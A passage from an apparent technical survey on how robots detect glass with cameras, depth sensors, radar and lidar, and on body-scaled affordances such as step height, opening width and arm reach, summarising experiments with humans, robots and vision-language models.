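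A model can score well on such tests and still report surfaces that don't exist. Xu and Huang (2026), in *Depth Any Seen*, tested a model that always outputs every layer it has room for. On real photographs, it predicted a surface in 98.4% of the cases where the layer was labeled absent. Such a model may correctly order the surfaces behind a window, but it can't distinguish a window from a brick wall because it reports something behind both. Training a model to also predict whether each surface exists reduced the figure to 11.6%, but accuracy at ordering the real surfaces fell from 67.4% to 61.7%.

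### Ultrasound and radar

Glass reflects well over 99% of an ultrasonic pulse travelling through air because it is much denser and stiffer than air, and its transparency to light makes no difference. *BatDeck* (2024) tested an ultrasonic sensor meant for very small drones at distances of up to four metres and found that it performed about as well on a glass front as on concrete.

However, an ultrasonic sensor gives little information about direction. The BatDeck sensor had a 55° field of view, and when it faced a wall at 45°, the main echo came from the nearest part of the wall, not the point straight ahead. A robot can therefore detect something two metres away without detecting where the pane ends and the open doorway begins. A smooth surface can also deflect the pulse away from the sensor, just as it deflects light. *Simultaneous localization and mapping by using Low-Cost Ultrasonic Sensor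 for Underwater crawler* (2023) adds that soft materials absorb the sound and that neighbouring sensors can pick up each other's echoes. In the drone flights of *Saranga* (2026), obstacles outside the sensors' effective beam were one of the main causes of failure.

Radar detects glass because glass reflects more of a radar signal than of light, as the earlier formula shows. Grover and colleagues used a radar at 60.5 gigahertz, where glass has a relative permittivity of about 6 to 8. The refractive index is roughly the square root of that, or 2.4 to 2.8, so each surface reflects about 18% to 23% of the signal, compared with 4% for light. The total reflection from a pane varies with its thickness, because at a wavelength of five millimetres the reflections from the front and back can strengthen or cancel each other.

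Their radar had a beam about 40° wide and could not tell directions apart within it. Three metres ahead, the beam is more than two metres across, wide enough to cover both a glass panel and the open door next to it. They therefore used the radar only to narrow down where a camera-based model should look for glass.

More elaborate radars have much finer resolution. The one in *CRADMap* (2025) resolves directions to 1.4°, or about seven centimetres at three metres. But its 77-gigahertz signal also passed through a three-centimetre wall of opaque plastic boards, and the radar detected the metal studs behind it in 84% of cases. A robot that relies on radar to avoid glass could thus have trouble detecting a plastic partition that any camera would pick up. In *FuseGrasp* (2025), a 60-gigahertz radar detected a pair of glass cups better than a 7.29-gigahertz one, partly because the higher frequency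 penetrates less.

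## How well learned systems find glass

A clean pane still leaves traces in a robot's sensor data, such as a frame in the camera image, a hole in the depth image or a small bright patch in the lidar scan. Engineers have built detectors that look for each of these. Most are neural networks trained to label the pixels that show glass, but the two lidar methods described below use hand-written rules.

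Researchers usually score a glass detector by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels marked as glass in both the detector's output and a reference mask, divided by the number marked in either. Suppose a pane covers 1,000 pixels, and a network marks 900 of them plus 100 pixels of wall. The IoU is 900/1,100, or 82%. Recall is the share of the glass that the network found, and precision is the share of the marked pixels that are glass. Both are 90% here. Low recall is the greater danger for a moving robot, because glass that the network misses can become free space on the map.

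### Finding glass in colour images

Early networks learned to recognise glass from its surroundings, boundaries and reflections. Later ones also used ghosting, the faint double image created when the front and back of a pane each reflect the room.

The best scores on the older glass datasets come from Lu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Glass Surface Detection Grounded in 3D Visual Geometry*. Their network builds on VGGT, a model that infers the three-dimensional shape of a scene from photographs. VGGT reports the background behind glass, like many of the depth models in the previous section, so the researchers corrected its output before training on it:

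1. VGGT estimates a depth for every pixel of a training photograph.
2. Wherever the reference mask shows glass, the software replaces VGGT's depth with one interpolated from the nearest pixels that are not glass, since most panes are flat. If the frame is 2 metres away on the left and 3 metres away on the right, a pixel halfway between them gets 2.5 metres. The software does the same vertically and averages the two results.
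3. The network trains on the corrected depths and the glass masks together. One of its modules looks for a loss of fine detail, because glass slightly dulls whatever is behind it.

Once trained, the network needs only a single colour image. The table below compares its IoU for glass with that of GDNet (2020), GlassWizard (2025) and SAM 3, a general segmentation model, on four datasets from 2020 to 2022. Lu and colleagues retrained the competing glass detectors under the same settings.

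| Dataset | GDNet | SAM 3 | GlassWizard | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDD | 88.7% | 92.9% | 93.3% | 95.6% |
| GSD | 83.0% | 89.6% | 90.4% | 91.9% |
| HSO | 79.3% | 87.2% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| Trans10K-Stuff | 88.3% | 91.1% | 92.8% | 93.9% |

The corrected depths contribute little to these scores. The full network scored 93.2% on the four test sets combined, and a version trained on VGGT's uncorrected depths scored 93.0%. Replacing VGGT with the image encoder from SAM 3 gave 92.3%. But leaving out the step that adapts VGGT's weights to the task lowered the score to 88.3%. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from adapting a large pretrained model.

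A high average can also hide the errors that matter most for a robot. An average IoU of 96% over 100 images could mean that every mask is slightly too small, in which case a robot would probably still stop in front of every pane. It could also mean that 96 masks are perfect and the system missed the other four panes entirely, so the robot could drive into them.

Lu and colleagues did not test their network on a robot. It can fail when the glass is very close to the camera, as with a car windscreen, because the picture then shows too little of the surroundings. A robot driving towards a pane gets this close just before impact, so it would have to detect the glass earlier and remember it. The network also processes only about 8.5 images a second on a powerful desktop graphics card, so a robot moving at one metre per second would travel about 12 centimetres between images.

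### Using missing depth as a cue

A network that receives both colour and depth images can learn to treat the depth camera's gaps and wrong distances as signs of glass. The method published with RGB-D GSD, a dataset of 3,009 paired colour and depth images, also gives its network a map of where depth readings are missing.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Glass Surface Segmentation with an RGB-D Camera via Weighted Feature Fusion*, used a simpler design without that map. Their network extracts features from the two images separately and then blends them:

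f = w × r + (1 − w) × d

Here r is a feature from the colour image, d is the matching feature from the depth image, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The network calculates w from the images, so it can rely less on depth when the readings are poor. However, each feature gets one weight for the whole image, so w can't give depth more influence at one doorway than at another in the same image.

The researchers also collected the MJU-Glass dataset with a service robot that drove through real buildings and recorded images from two viewpoints. Adding the blending step to PSPNet, an existing segmentation network, improved boundary IoU by 7.49%. This measure covers only the area around the edge of the glass, where a robot has to distinguish a closed panel from the open door beside it. The score measures how well the network labels recorded images, not whether a robot using it would avoid collisions.

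A network can score well without depth images. Lu and colleagues also tested their colour-only network on RGB-D GSD, without training it on that dataset, and it reached an IoU of 81.2%. The colour-plus-depth method published with the dataset scored 74.2%. The two networks differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

### Colour and depth on a Pioneer robot

Amasiatu and Ameen (2026), in *RGB versus Early-Fusion RGB-D Glass Segmentation*, isolated the effect of adding depth. They trained two copies of SegFormer-B0, a lightweight segmentation network, on the same 2,040 images from RGB-D GSD. One copy received only the three colour channels, and the other also received raw depth as a fourth channel. They used another 360 images to choose the best version of each network and 609 to test it. They then put both on a Pioneer P3-DX, a wheeled research robot,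 with a first-generation Kinect depth camera.

| Measure | Colour only | Colour plus depth |
|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU, 360 validation images | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Mean IoU, 609 test images | 82.3% | 81.6% |
| IoU for glass, test images | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| Recall for glass, test images | 83.8% | 80.8% |
| Precision for glass, test images | 82.4% | 83.7% |
| Robot runs towards glass in which the network triggered a stop | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

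(Mean IoU averages the scores for glass and background.)

The robot's software triggered a stop when the share of pixels marked as glass in the central third of an image reached a threshold. At thresholds of 0.30 and 0.35, both networks triggered a stop in every run towards glass. Each network then had one run at 0.40 and one at 0.60. The colour-only network triggered a stop in both runs and the other network in neither, but a separate safety stop based on distance halted the robot before it touched the glass. In ten runs without glass, neither network triggered a false stop at any threshold, so the higher thresholds brought no benefit in these trials.

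A difference of 1.3 points in IoU thus led to a difference of two missed stops in five runs. One reason may be that the stopping rule is all or nothing. Suppose glass fills 49% of the central third. A network that finds 84% of it marks 41% of the region and triggers a stop at a threshold of 0.40, while one that finds 81% marks just under 40% and lets the robot continue. The difference may also be partly due to chance. If two of the ten runs towards glass were going to fail with either network, the chance that both would be runs using the colour-plus-depth network is two in nine.

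Amasiatu and Ameen suggest three reasons why depth did not help. Near glass, the raw depth readings mix missing values with distances to the background behind it. The network also combined depth with colour in its first layer, before it could learn which readings were reliable. Finally, patterns that helped on the validation images were less reliable on the test images. The experiment can't show how much each reason mattered. Its result applies to adding raw depth at the first layer, and the researchers think depth could still help in a network that processes it separately or estimates its reliability.

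### Comparing lidar intensity at different heights

A lidar provides its own light, so darkness and glare affect it less than they affect a camera. Weerakoon, Sathyamoorthy and colleagues (2024), in *TOPGN*, used the small patch of glass that a lidar does detect, where the beam meets the pane at a right angle. On an upright pane, this patch is at the height of the lidar, which was 50 centimetres on their robot. Their method works in four steps:

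1. The software sorts the lidar returns into three height bands, from the floor to 30 centimetres, from 30 to 70 and from 70 to 90. For each band, it adds up the brightness of the returns in every cell of a floor plan.
2. It looks for cells that are bright in the middle band but less than about a third as bright in the other two. An opaque wall normally reflects in all three bands, so this pattern suggests glass.
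3. It draws a line through the bright patch, at right angles to the beam, and extends it on each side by the robot's radius of 30 centimetres. The route planner treats the line as a wall.
4. It repeats this almost 50 times a second, so the line slides along the pane as the robot moves.

This helps even when the robot approaches at an angle and the bright patch is to one side of its course. In the earlier example of an approach at 30° to the perpendicular, the line starts to overlap the path of a robot 60 centimetres wide when the pane is about 1.1 metres away.

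On the researchers' own test set, which included strong light, motion blur and curved panes, TOPGN had a mean IoU of 87.2%. GDNet scored 50.2% and TransLab, another network from 2020, scored 56.4%. But TOPGN was scored on marking obstacles on a floor plan, while the other two were scored on labelling pixels in photographs. The robot trials are a fairer comparison. A Turtlebot 2 made ten attempts in each of five scenes, and an attempt succeeded only if the robot reached its goal without colliding or freezing. The table shows the number of successes and includes Glass-SLAM, an earlier lidar method that maps glass.

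| Scene | Ordinary lidar | GDNet | TransLab | Glass-SLAM | TOPGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One open and one closed glass door, with strong backlight | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Reflective surfaces and several bright lights | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Outdoors in low light | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Curved acrylic | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Mirrors, clear PVC and acrylic sheets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total out of 50 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 41 |

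GDNet scores 88.7% on GDD, but the robot using it reached its goal in only eight of 50 attempts. Weerakoon and colleagues attribute the two image networks' poor results to difficult lighting, motion blur and a camera that often didn't have the curved acrylic in view. In most attempts the networks mistook open floor for glass, and the robot froze or moved back and forth. In the earlier calculation, these errors count as needless stops, not collisions. Newer networks might do better, since the best score on GDD has risen by seven points, but a higher score on photographs doesn't show whether a robot would freeze less often.

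In the first scene, TOPGN sometimes extended its line across the open door beside the closed one, and the robot froze. The robot also collided in some attempts, which the researchers attribute to narrow passages and strongly curved glass. They prove that a path crossing none of the lines avoids all transparent obstacles at that moment, but the proof assumes that the obstacles are smooth and have nothing in front of them. The method also needs a lidar that scans at several heights, and it can miss a pane lower than the lidar.

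### Accumulating rare lidar returns

Many cheaper lidars scan at only one height, so they can't use TOPGN. *Glass Wall Detection Without the Use of Expensive Sensors*, an announcement from the South Korean research institute DGIST, describes PINMAP, a method for inexpensive lidars. These sensors only occasionally register a point on glass. PINMAP collects the points as the robot moves and calculates how likely it is that a glass wall is there. It runs on top of Cartographer, a common mapping program, and the Nav2 navigation package, so it needs no extra hardware.

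Rare returns can be enough to detect glass, as Bayes' rule shows, though PINMAP's exact formula may differ. Suppose a lidar gets a return from a pane in 5% of scans and a false return from empty space in 0.1%. A single return is then 50 times as likely if the cell contains glass. A scan with no return is only about 5% more likely if the cell is empty, so it takes 78 such scans to cancel one return. In the earlier map example, each empty reading counted as four-to-one evidence of open space, so three would be enough to cancel it. This calculation assumes that scans are independent, so it fails if the robot stays at an angle from which the glass never produces a return.

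DGIST reports that PINMAP detected glass walls with 96.77% accuracy in an experiment at the institute, while Cartographer alone detected almost none with the same lidar. The research appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Instrumentation and Measurement* in May 2025. The improvement is large, but DGIST's announcement covers a single site and doesn't give the number of walls, the number of collisions, or how often PINMAP marked open space as glass. PINMAP also needs time to accumulate lidar returns, so a robot may reach an unfamiliar pane before it has enough returns to detect it.

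### A general model at a closed glass door

Some robots have no glass detector and rely on a general vision-language model to choose each movement from the camera image. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen such models in simulated buildings. In one test, each model had to follow written directions using a single forward-facing colour camera. It could move forward, turn left, turn right or stop. After each command, the interface reported how many actions it had executed but not whether the robot had moved, so a model could discover that something was in the way only by comparing pictures.

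Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in an average of 82.3% of episodes over three runs of 100, compared with 94% for a human tester. Zhou and colleagues examined one run, in which it failed 18 times. Seven failures involved a wrong landmark or turn, five involved stopping in the wrong place, and four involved searching too far away. In the other two, the robot got stuck.

Glass played a part in one of those two episodes. The left panels of a sliding door were closed glass, and a patio sofa blocked the right side. The model pressed the robot into the glass and the blocked doorway for 150 steps before the robot squeezed through on the right. It then stopped in the door frame, 6.85 metres from the goal. In the other episode, which had no glass, the robot caught on the threshold of an open door, and the model kept receiving the same view for about 100 steps.

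Forward movements silently failed in ten of the 18 episodes, with obstacles that included an ottoman, a kitchen counter and a bench. These objects are easy to see, so transparency can't explain why the model kept trying to move forward. The missing collision signal is a better explanation. Contact feedback, discussed in a later section, would address this problem whether the obstacle was glass or wood.

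A separate copy of Opus 5.5 analyzed the logs and images, and no human independently checked its findings. The analysis covered only the failures. Success depended on where the robot stopped, so the model may also have pushed against glass in some of the 82 successful episodes.

When Zhou and colleagues added suggested waypoints and a map built from colour and depth images, Opus 5.5's success rate rose to 88%. This gain may be smaller in a real building with a lot of glass. The glass door was a solid surface in the simulation, so a simulated depth camera would probably measure the distance to it correctly, but a real one might measure the distance to the patio behind it.

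General-purpose models can sometimes recognise real glass. In one of 31 trials on a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot, another Claude model, Fable 5, recognised the robot's reflection in a glass door.

### Glass and other causes of collisions

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *3DGSNav*, also used a Go2, which searched an office and a hotel for objects such as a chair or a pair of slippers. Their software uses a depth camera to build a three-dimensional model of the surroundings, then renders pictures of places the robot could explore, and a vision-language model chooses between them. The robot succeeded in 25 of 36 trials (69.44%). The researchers report that the depth camera was prone to fail at glass, strong reflections and structures with many gaps. Bad readings spoiled both the map and the rendered pictures, which impaired the vision-language model's reasoning and made navigation less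 safe. The 11 failures included planning errors, collisions and detection errors, but the researchers did not report how many were caused by glass.

In other tests on real robots, researchers recorded many collisions but did not name glass as a cause. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, gave two systems the same spoken-style instructions in ten places, including libraries, cafés and a garden. A system with only a colour camera succeeded in 22% of its 100 episodes and collided in 51%. One with a panoramic camera and a lidar succeeded in 51% and collided in 7%. The researchers attribute the first system's collisions to its narrow view and lack of distance measurements, and the second system's collisions to steps below the height of the lidar scan. The two systems also used different models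 and planning methods, so the lidar alone may not explain the whole difference.

In *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026) tested four models that steer a robot towards a goal image. They ran each model ten times in an office, using a tracked robot with no separate collision avoidance. The best model collided once and the worst nine times. The robot hit door frames, desks, chairs and pillars, all opaque. Guerrier and colleagues think that the training data contained too few examples of obstacles and recoveries, and that the models lack explicit geometric reasoning.

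| Study | Trials | Failures or collisions | Role of glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, Opus 5.5 | 100 simulated episodes | 18 failures | Contributed to one, along with a sofa |
| Zheng and colleagues | 36 on a real robot | 11 failures | Disrupted the depth camera, but no count |
| Wang and colleagues, colour camera only | 100 on a real robot | 51 collisions | Not named as a cause |
| Wang and colleagues, with lidar | 100 on a real robot | 7 collisions | None; low steps were the cause |
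| Guerrier and colleagues, office loop | 40 on a real robot | 17 collisions | Not named; the robots hit opaque objects |

A perfect glass detector would therefore have prevented few of the failures whose causes are known. But these figures don't show that glass is a minor hazard, because the robots may have approached few panes, and none of the four studies reports how many. In the TOPGN trials, where every scene contained transparent obstacles, the robot with ordinary lidar reached its goal in 2 of 50 attempts.

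## Seats, steps and gaps measured by the body

Glass misleads a robot because the robot's sensors get the position of the surface wrong. A stone ledge is much easier to measure. A depth camera may get its height right to within a centimetre or two, but the height alone doesn't show whether somebody could sit on it.

Gibson argued that a seat has to be knee-high for the person using it, and that its colour and texture don't matter. He likewise measured steps against the climber's legs and graspable objects against the hand. A person can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one, because the hand has to span two opposite sides.

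### Why a ratio works when a height does not

A body-scaled ratio is a dimension of the environment divided by a dimension of the actor's body, such as step height over leg length. Suppose two people have the same proportions, but one has legs 75 centimetres long and the other 90. The second person's legs are 1.2 times as long, so the highest step that person can climb is also 1.2 times as high. Dividing each person's highest step by their leg length therefore gives the same number.

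Warren (2021), in *Information Is Where You Find It*, compares such ratios with the Reynolds number, which engineers use to predict when flow will become turbulent in a pipe of any width. Both are dimensionless, so a critical value found at one size applies at others. For bodies, this works as long as their proportions are similar and geometry sets the limit.

William Warren tested the idea on stairs in 1984. *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* describes the experiment, in which a short group and a tall group judged whether they could climb steps of various heights. Warren took each person's limit to be the height they judged climbable half the time. The tall group's limit was higher in centimetres, but both groups' limits were about 0.88 of their leg length. A 70-centimetre step is therefore too high for someone with 75-centimetre legs (a ratio of 0.93) but not for someone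 with 90-centimetre legs (0.78).

Warren also derived the limit from the shape of the leg:

R = L + U − S

Here R is the highest climbable step, L is leg length, U is the length of the upper leg and S that of the lower leg. The hip is at height L. If the climber could swing the thigh straight up, the knee would be at L + U and the foot would hang S below it. If L is U + S, the formula reduces to R = 2U, and a limit of 0.88 implies that the thigh is 44% of the leg.

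### How wide an opening has to be

In 1987 Warren and Suzanne Whang asked small and large adults to walk naturally through openings of different widths. The large adults began turning their shoulders at wider openings than the small ones did, but both groups began at 1.3 times their own shoulder width. In a second experiment, people stood still or walked a short distance towards an opening and judged whether they could go through without turning. The limit for both groups was 1.16 times their shoulder width.

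For someone with shoulders 45 centimetres across, these ratios correspond to 59 and 52 centimetres. Warren suggests that slightly different instructions may explain the difference between them. People walking also leave a safety margin, which is larger for those whose bodies sway more. Bumblebees similarly start to turn sideways when an opening is narrower than about two wingspans, whatever their size.

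Near the limit, the same person fits through a gap on some attempts and not others, which a single critical ratio hides. Franchak and Adolph (2014), in *Affordances as Probabilistic Functions*, had people walk through the same doorways many times. On half of her attempts, a narrow-shouldered woman got through a 46.6-centimetre opening without turning. A broad-shouldered man needed 55.2 centimetres for the same success rate. He was also less consistent, with a spread of 1.4 centimetres compared with 0.7 for the woman.

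The spread matters when failure is much worse than stopping. Under the earlier rule for a collision 100 times as bad as a needless stop, an actor should go ahead only if the chance of success is above 99%. If the spread is the standard deviation of a normal curve, the man needs an opening of about 58.5 centimetres and the woman one of about 48.2. A robot that used the 50% limit as its threshold would hit the door frame on about half its attempts at that width.

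### Eye height as a measuring stick

People can usually tell whether they will fit through a doorway without measuring it or their shoulders. One explanation is that they judge the doorway's width against the height of their eyes above the floor.

Suppose a person with eye height E looks at an opening of width G, standing on the floor at a distance d. Let α be the angle from the horizon down to the base of the opening, and β half the angle between its two sides. Then tan α = E/d and tan β = G/(2d). Dividing one by the other removes the distance:

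G/E = 2 tan β / tan α

If a person's eyes are 160 centimetres above the floor and an opening five metres away is 80 centimetres wide, the tangent of the angle down to the base of the opening is 0.32, and the tangent of half the angle the opening spans is 0.08. Twice the second tangent divided by the first is 0.5, which is the ratio of the opening's width to eye height. At ten metres both tangents halve and the ratio stays the same. Shoulder width is about a quarter of eye height, so this opening is about twice as wide as the person's shoulders. The narrowest opening people judge they can walk through without turning their shoulders is 1.16 shoulder widths, or about 0.29 eye heights.

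Warren and Whang tested this by secretly raising the floor that people saw behind a screen. This made the base of the opening appear closer to the horizon, so the opening should look wider to someone who assumed they were standing on the same floor. As expected, people accepted narrower openings. Their limit was 0.29 of their eye height above the raised floor, almost the same as the 0.28 measured with the ordinary floor.

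Bourrelly, McIntyre and colleagues (2016), in *Perception of Affordance during Short-Term Exposure to Weightlessness in Parabolic Flight*, repeated the test with 16 people and a virtual doorway on a laptop. Raising the floor lowered the viewpoint from 155 to 130 centimetres, so someone relying entirely on eye height should have made the narrowest passable opening 16% narrower. People did make it narrower when the floor rose. They also chose narrower openings in weightlessness than on the ground, but their sense of where their eyes were in the scene shifted too, so eye height could still explain that result.

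Eye height only helps if the person knows how it relates to the rest of the body, and this relationship can change. In 1987 Leonard Mark strapped blocks ten centimetres high under people's feet and asked which surfaces they could sit on. Suppose someone's eyes are normally 160 centimetres above the floor and the highest seat they can sit on is 72 centimetres, a ratio of 0.45. The blocks raise the eyes to 170 and the highest seat to 82, but applying the old ratio to the new eye height gives only 76.5, which is 5.5 centimetres too low.

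*Relating spatial perspective taking to the perception of other's affordances* (Creem-Regehr, Gagnon and colleagues, 2013) reports that people's judgements returned to their usual limit, relative to their new height, over 30 trials, even though they never practised sitting down. In a follow-up, Mark and others found that people adjusted if they could walk about, lean or move their heads. Looking through a peephole or resting the head against a wall made adjusting much harder, so small body movements seem to supply the information people need to adjust.

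A robot could make the same mistake as a person on blocks. A robot 60 centimetres wide with its camera 40 centimetres above the floor needs an opening at least 1.5 camera heights wide. If an engineer lowers the camera to 30 centimetres but leaves the ratio at 1.5, the software will accept a 45-centimetre opening, which is too narrow for the robot.

Photographs raise a related problem because they show the photographer's viewpoint. When tall and short boys and men judged steps from projected images, their answers did not differ with their height, contrary to what Warren's experiment would suggest. This may be because everyone saw the steps from the same height. The experiment doesn't settle this, but it is a reason for caution about tests that ask people to judge from a picture alone what a person can climb.

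Danger also changes people's judgements. *Mind the Gap* (2019) tested how wide a gap children, teenagers and adults thought they could step across in virtual reality. The average limit was 0.72 of eye height at ground level and 0.66 at a simulated height of 15 metres. The gaps and the participants' bodies were the same at both heights, so people were presumably more cautious because a fall from 15 metres would be more dangerous.

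### One ledge and three people

The example below involves three people who might step onto a ledge 45 centimetres high. The measurements are made up but realistic. In Warren's experiment, leg length meant standing height minus sitting height, according to *Climbability*.

| | Adult | Young child | Adult wheelchair user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg length | 84 cm | 46 cm | 84 cm |
| Ledge height over leg length | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
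| Can step up, according to the 0.88 limit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can step up in practice | Yes | No, but may climb up using hands | No, if unable to stand |

The ratio is right for the adult and the child. It also explains the seat, since 45 centimetres is about knee height for the adult and well above it for the child. The ratio is wrong about stepping for the wheelchair user, because it only applies to people whose legs can carry them.

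For sitting, the ratio of the ledge's height to the wheelchair seat's height would be more useful. If the seat is 50 centimetres high and the ledge is 45, the ratio is 0.9, and the user might slide across. But getting back means lifting the whole body five centimetres with the arms. Whether that is possible depends on the user's strength and balance, and on whether there is room to park the chair alongside. Two users with identical chairs and measurements may well differ in whether they can use the ledge.

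Joint range can matter just as much. If the first adult's hip bends only until the thigh is horizontal, then in Warren's geometry the knee stays level with the hip and the foot hangs a distance S below it. The highest step is then L − S, the length of the thigh. For this adult it falls from 74 to 37 centimetres, which puts the ledge out of range even though the leg is the same length. Researchers who tested older adults found that leg length alone did not predict how high a step they could climb, but a model that also included leg strength and flexibility did.

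What a body can manage also depends on experience. Franchak and Adolph combined data from 178 babies, aged 10 to 18 months, who had walked down slopes of varying steepness. Age accounted for 41% of the variation in how steep a slope they could manage, while time since they began walking accounted for 60%. Softness also affects which gaps a body can fit through. Adults' torsos compress by three or four centimetres when they squeeze sideways through a doorway, which a robot with a rigid shell can't do.

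People don't automatically allow for a change in their body's width. Creem-Regehr and colleagues describe an experiment in which novice wheelchair users judged that they could pass through openings only 0.92 times as wide as the chair, or about 60 centimetres for a 65-centimetre chair. Their judgements improved over eight days of practice but remained worse than their judgements on foot. In another experiment, people who had wielded a T-shaped object to get a sense of its length allowed for its width almost at once when holding it at the waist. The difference may lie in how much each group could learn about its new width before judging.

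### Reach, and what other people can do

People tend to overestimate how far they can reach by about 10% when asked whether they can reach something. Weast and Proffitt (2018), in *Can I reach that?*, instead asked people to look at a target, close their eyes, and then touch the place where they remembered it, or point if they thought it was out of reach. The overestimate fell to about 2%. For someone with a reach of 80 centimetres, that would reduce the error from about eight centimetres to less than two.

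Deliberating may cause part of the larger error. Heft (1993), in *A Methodological Note on Overestimates of Reaching Distance*, found that people overestimated their reach when judging it was the main task, and hypothesised that estimates would improve as the judgement became less analytical. Alternatively, people may imagine leaning and stretching with the whole body, while many experiments strap the trunk to a chair. In either case, a robot that asks a person "Can you reach this?" is asking for the less accurate kind of judgement.

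A helper also has to judge someone else's reach, which people do well. In one experiment covered by Creem-Regehr and colleagues, observers standing on the floor or on steps of two heights estimated how high another person could reach, and their estimates were close to that person's true limit. Even young children allow for another person's size and for the height gained by standing on tiptoe. People who judged the highest seat another person could use scaled their answers to that person's legs, not their own.

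Observers are less accurate at judging what another person can do when size isn't the main limit. How high someone can jump and reach depends on strength and coordination, which observers can't see when the person is just standing. Watching the person lift something improved observers' estimates, but watching the same person twist at the waist did not. Basketball players were better than novices at judging another person's jump, but no better at judging seat height.

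Adults who estimated what a five-year-old boy could do showed the same pattern. Seeing the boy act improved their estimates of his step length and jumping reach, but had little effect on their estimates of his standing reach. Without such information, observers may base their estimates on their own bodies. In another experiment, people who had walked in ankle weights lowered their estimates of both their own jumping reach and that of another person who wore no weights.

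### A human-sized boundary in language models

The experiments so far tested one action at a time. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Body size as a metric for the affordable world*, looked for an effect of body size across many actions. They showed 528 people pictures of everyday objects and asked which ones afforded each of 14 actions, such as sitting or grasping. The answers gave each of the 24 inanimate objects a profile of 14 percentages, one for each action. They then grouped the objects by size and calculated how well the profiles of neighbouring groups matched.

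Most neighbouring groups had similar profiles, with correlations above 0.45. The correlation fell to about zero between the groups averaging 77 and 146 centimetres, a break roughly at the size of a human body. People mostly described the smaller objects as things to grasp, hold or throw, and the larger ones as things to sit or stand on.

To check whether this was a coincidence, Feng and colleagues asked other people to imagine being the size of a cat or an elephant. The boundary moved down at cat size. It appeared to move up at elephant size, but that shift was not statistically significant.

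The researchers then gave the task to four language models, using the names of the objects instead of pictures. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed a smaller dip at the same place as people did, but only GPT-4's was statistically significant, and only narrowly (p = 0.046). The older and smaller models BERT and GPT-2 showed no reliable boundary. Text written by people with human bodies therefore seems to carry some information about what those bodies can do. The journal, eLife, rated the study valuable but its evidence incomplete.

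GPT-4, released in 2023, is the newest model in the study, so the results don't show how current models would perform. The researchers also asked people, but not the models, to imagine a different body. A more direct test is to give a model a capability profile, which describes one actor's size, mobility and ability to operate things. The next section explains this test.

Even a much stronger boundary of this kind would be of limited use to a robot, because it separates things that people pick up from things that people sit on but doesn't give the height at which a particular person can no longer sit down. Feng and colleagues point out that a robot or a self-driving car may also be a very different size from a human. When they asked GPT-4 how large a body built for it might be, it suggested about 5 feet 6 inches. A model that assumed a body of that size while steering a knee-high delivery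 robot would overestimate the height of the kerbs the robot could climb.

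## Judging reach and passage for a particular robot or user

A robot that works for people has to judge what both its own body and the user's can do, because the two may need different routes to the same place. Su, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CapNav*, give the example of a trip from a basement foyer to a rest area on the top floor. A wheelchair user has to take the lift, while a four-legged robot has to take the stairs because it can't operate the lift. If the robot plans the route for its own body, it will lead the wheelchair user to the stairs.

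In a handover, the robot and the person have to reach the same point. A robot may easily hold out a mug 75 centimetres from a person's chest, but if the person's elbow doesn't straighten, they might have to lean out of their chair to take it.

### Calculating reach from joint limits

How far an arm can reach depends on the lengths of its segments and the angles its joints allow. Take an arm with two segments, of lengths L₁ and L₂. If the elbow is bent by an angle b from straight, the distance from the shoulder to the hand is

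d = √(L₁² + L₂² + 2L₁L₂ cos b)

An arm with segments of 40 and 30 centimetres reaches 70 centimetres when straight. If the elbow bends by at most 120°, the hand can't get closer to the shoulder than about 36 centimetres. A cup 50 centimetres from the shoulder is within reach, while one at 80 centimetres is too far and one at 25 is too close. The shoulder's limits also rule out some directions.

Most robot arms have six or seven joints, so software usually samples their positions. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *PhysVLM*, do this in four steps:

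1. The software picks many combinations of joint angles within the arm's limits. For each one it multiplies together a matrix per joint, which encodes the joint's angle and the geometry of the attached segment. The product gives the gripper's position.
2. It divides the space around the robot into small cubes and records which ones the gripper can get to. It does this once, in advance, because even 20 angles for each of six joints make 64 million combinations.
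3. It converts the depth camera's image into points in the robot's coordinates and looks up the cube that each point falls in.
4. It greys out the parts of the depth image that are out of reach.

A vision-language model called PhysVLM then receives this reach map along with the ordinary colour image, so it doesn't have to work out reach from joint angles. PhysVLM scored 71.0% on 1,300 questions about six robot arms, compared with 57.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o using the colour image alone and 61.3% for GPT-4o with the reach map added. A question such as whether a cup is within reach has only two answers, so 57% may not be much better than guessing.

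PhysVLM's lead came from simulated scenes with four arms that also appeared in its training data. With two real arms that were new to it, it scored 64.1% and 63.0%, while GPT-4o with the reach map scored 66.6% and 68.1%. The map seems to help more reliably than the special training. An ordinary depth image is a poor substitute because it shows the distance to each object but not the arm's limits. With depth images instead of the map, PhysVLM's score fell from 74.8% to 62.4% in simulation and from 63.5% to 58.1% on the real arms.

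The models also planned tasks such as putting one object into another. When everything was within reach, GPT-4o succeeded in 75.9% of attempts and PhysVLM in 69.2%. When some objects were out of reach and the plan had to include moving closer, GPT-4o's success rate fell to 35.8% and PhysVLM's to 48.4%.

The reach map covers only the gripper's position. It doesn't show whether a shelf blocks the arm or whether the gripper can approach at a useful angle. Errors in the depth camera's measurements also affect the map. If the camera measures the distance to a cup through a glass cabinet door, the map can mark the cup as reachable even though the door is shut.

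### Models that take the body as an input

The best place to grip an object also depends on the body gripping it. Wright (2025), in *Embodiment Matters*, trained a network to predict a contact point from a picture of an object and a label for the body, either a human hand or a two-fingered gripper. The hand examples came from videos of people. For the gripper, Wright used recordings of a remotely operated robot arm and took the midpoint between the fingers when they closed as the contact point.

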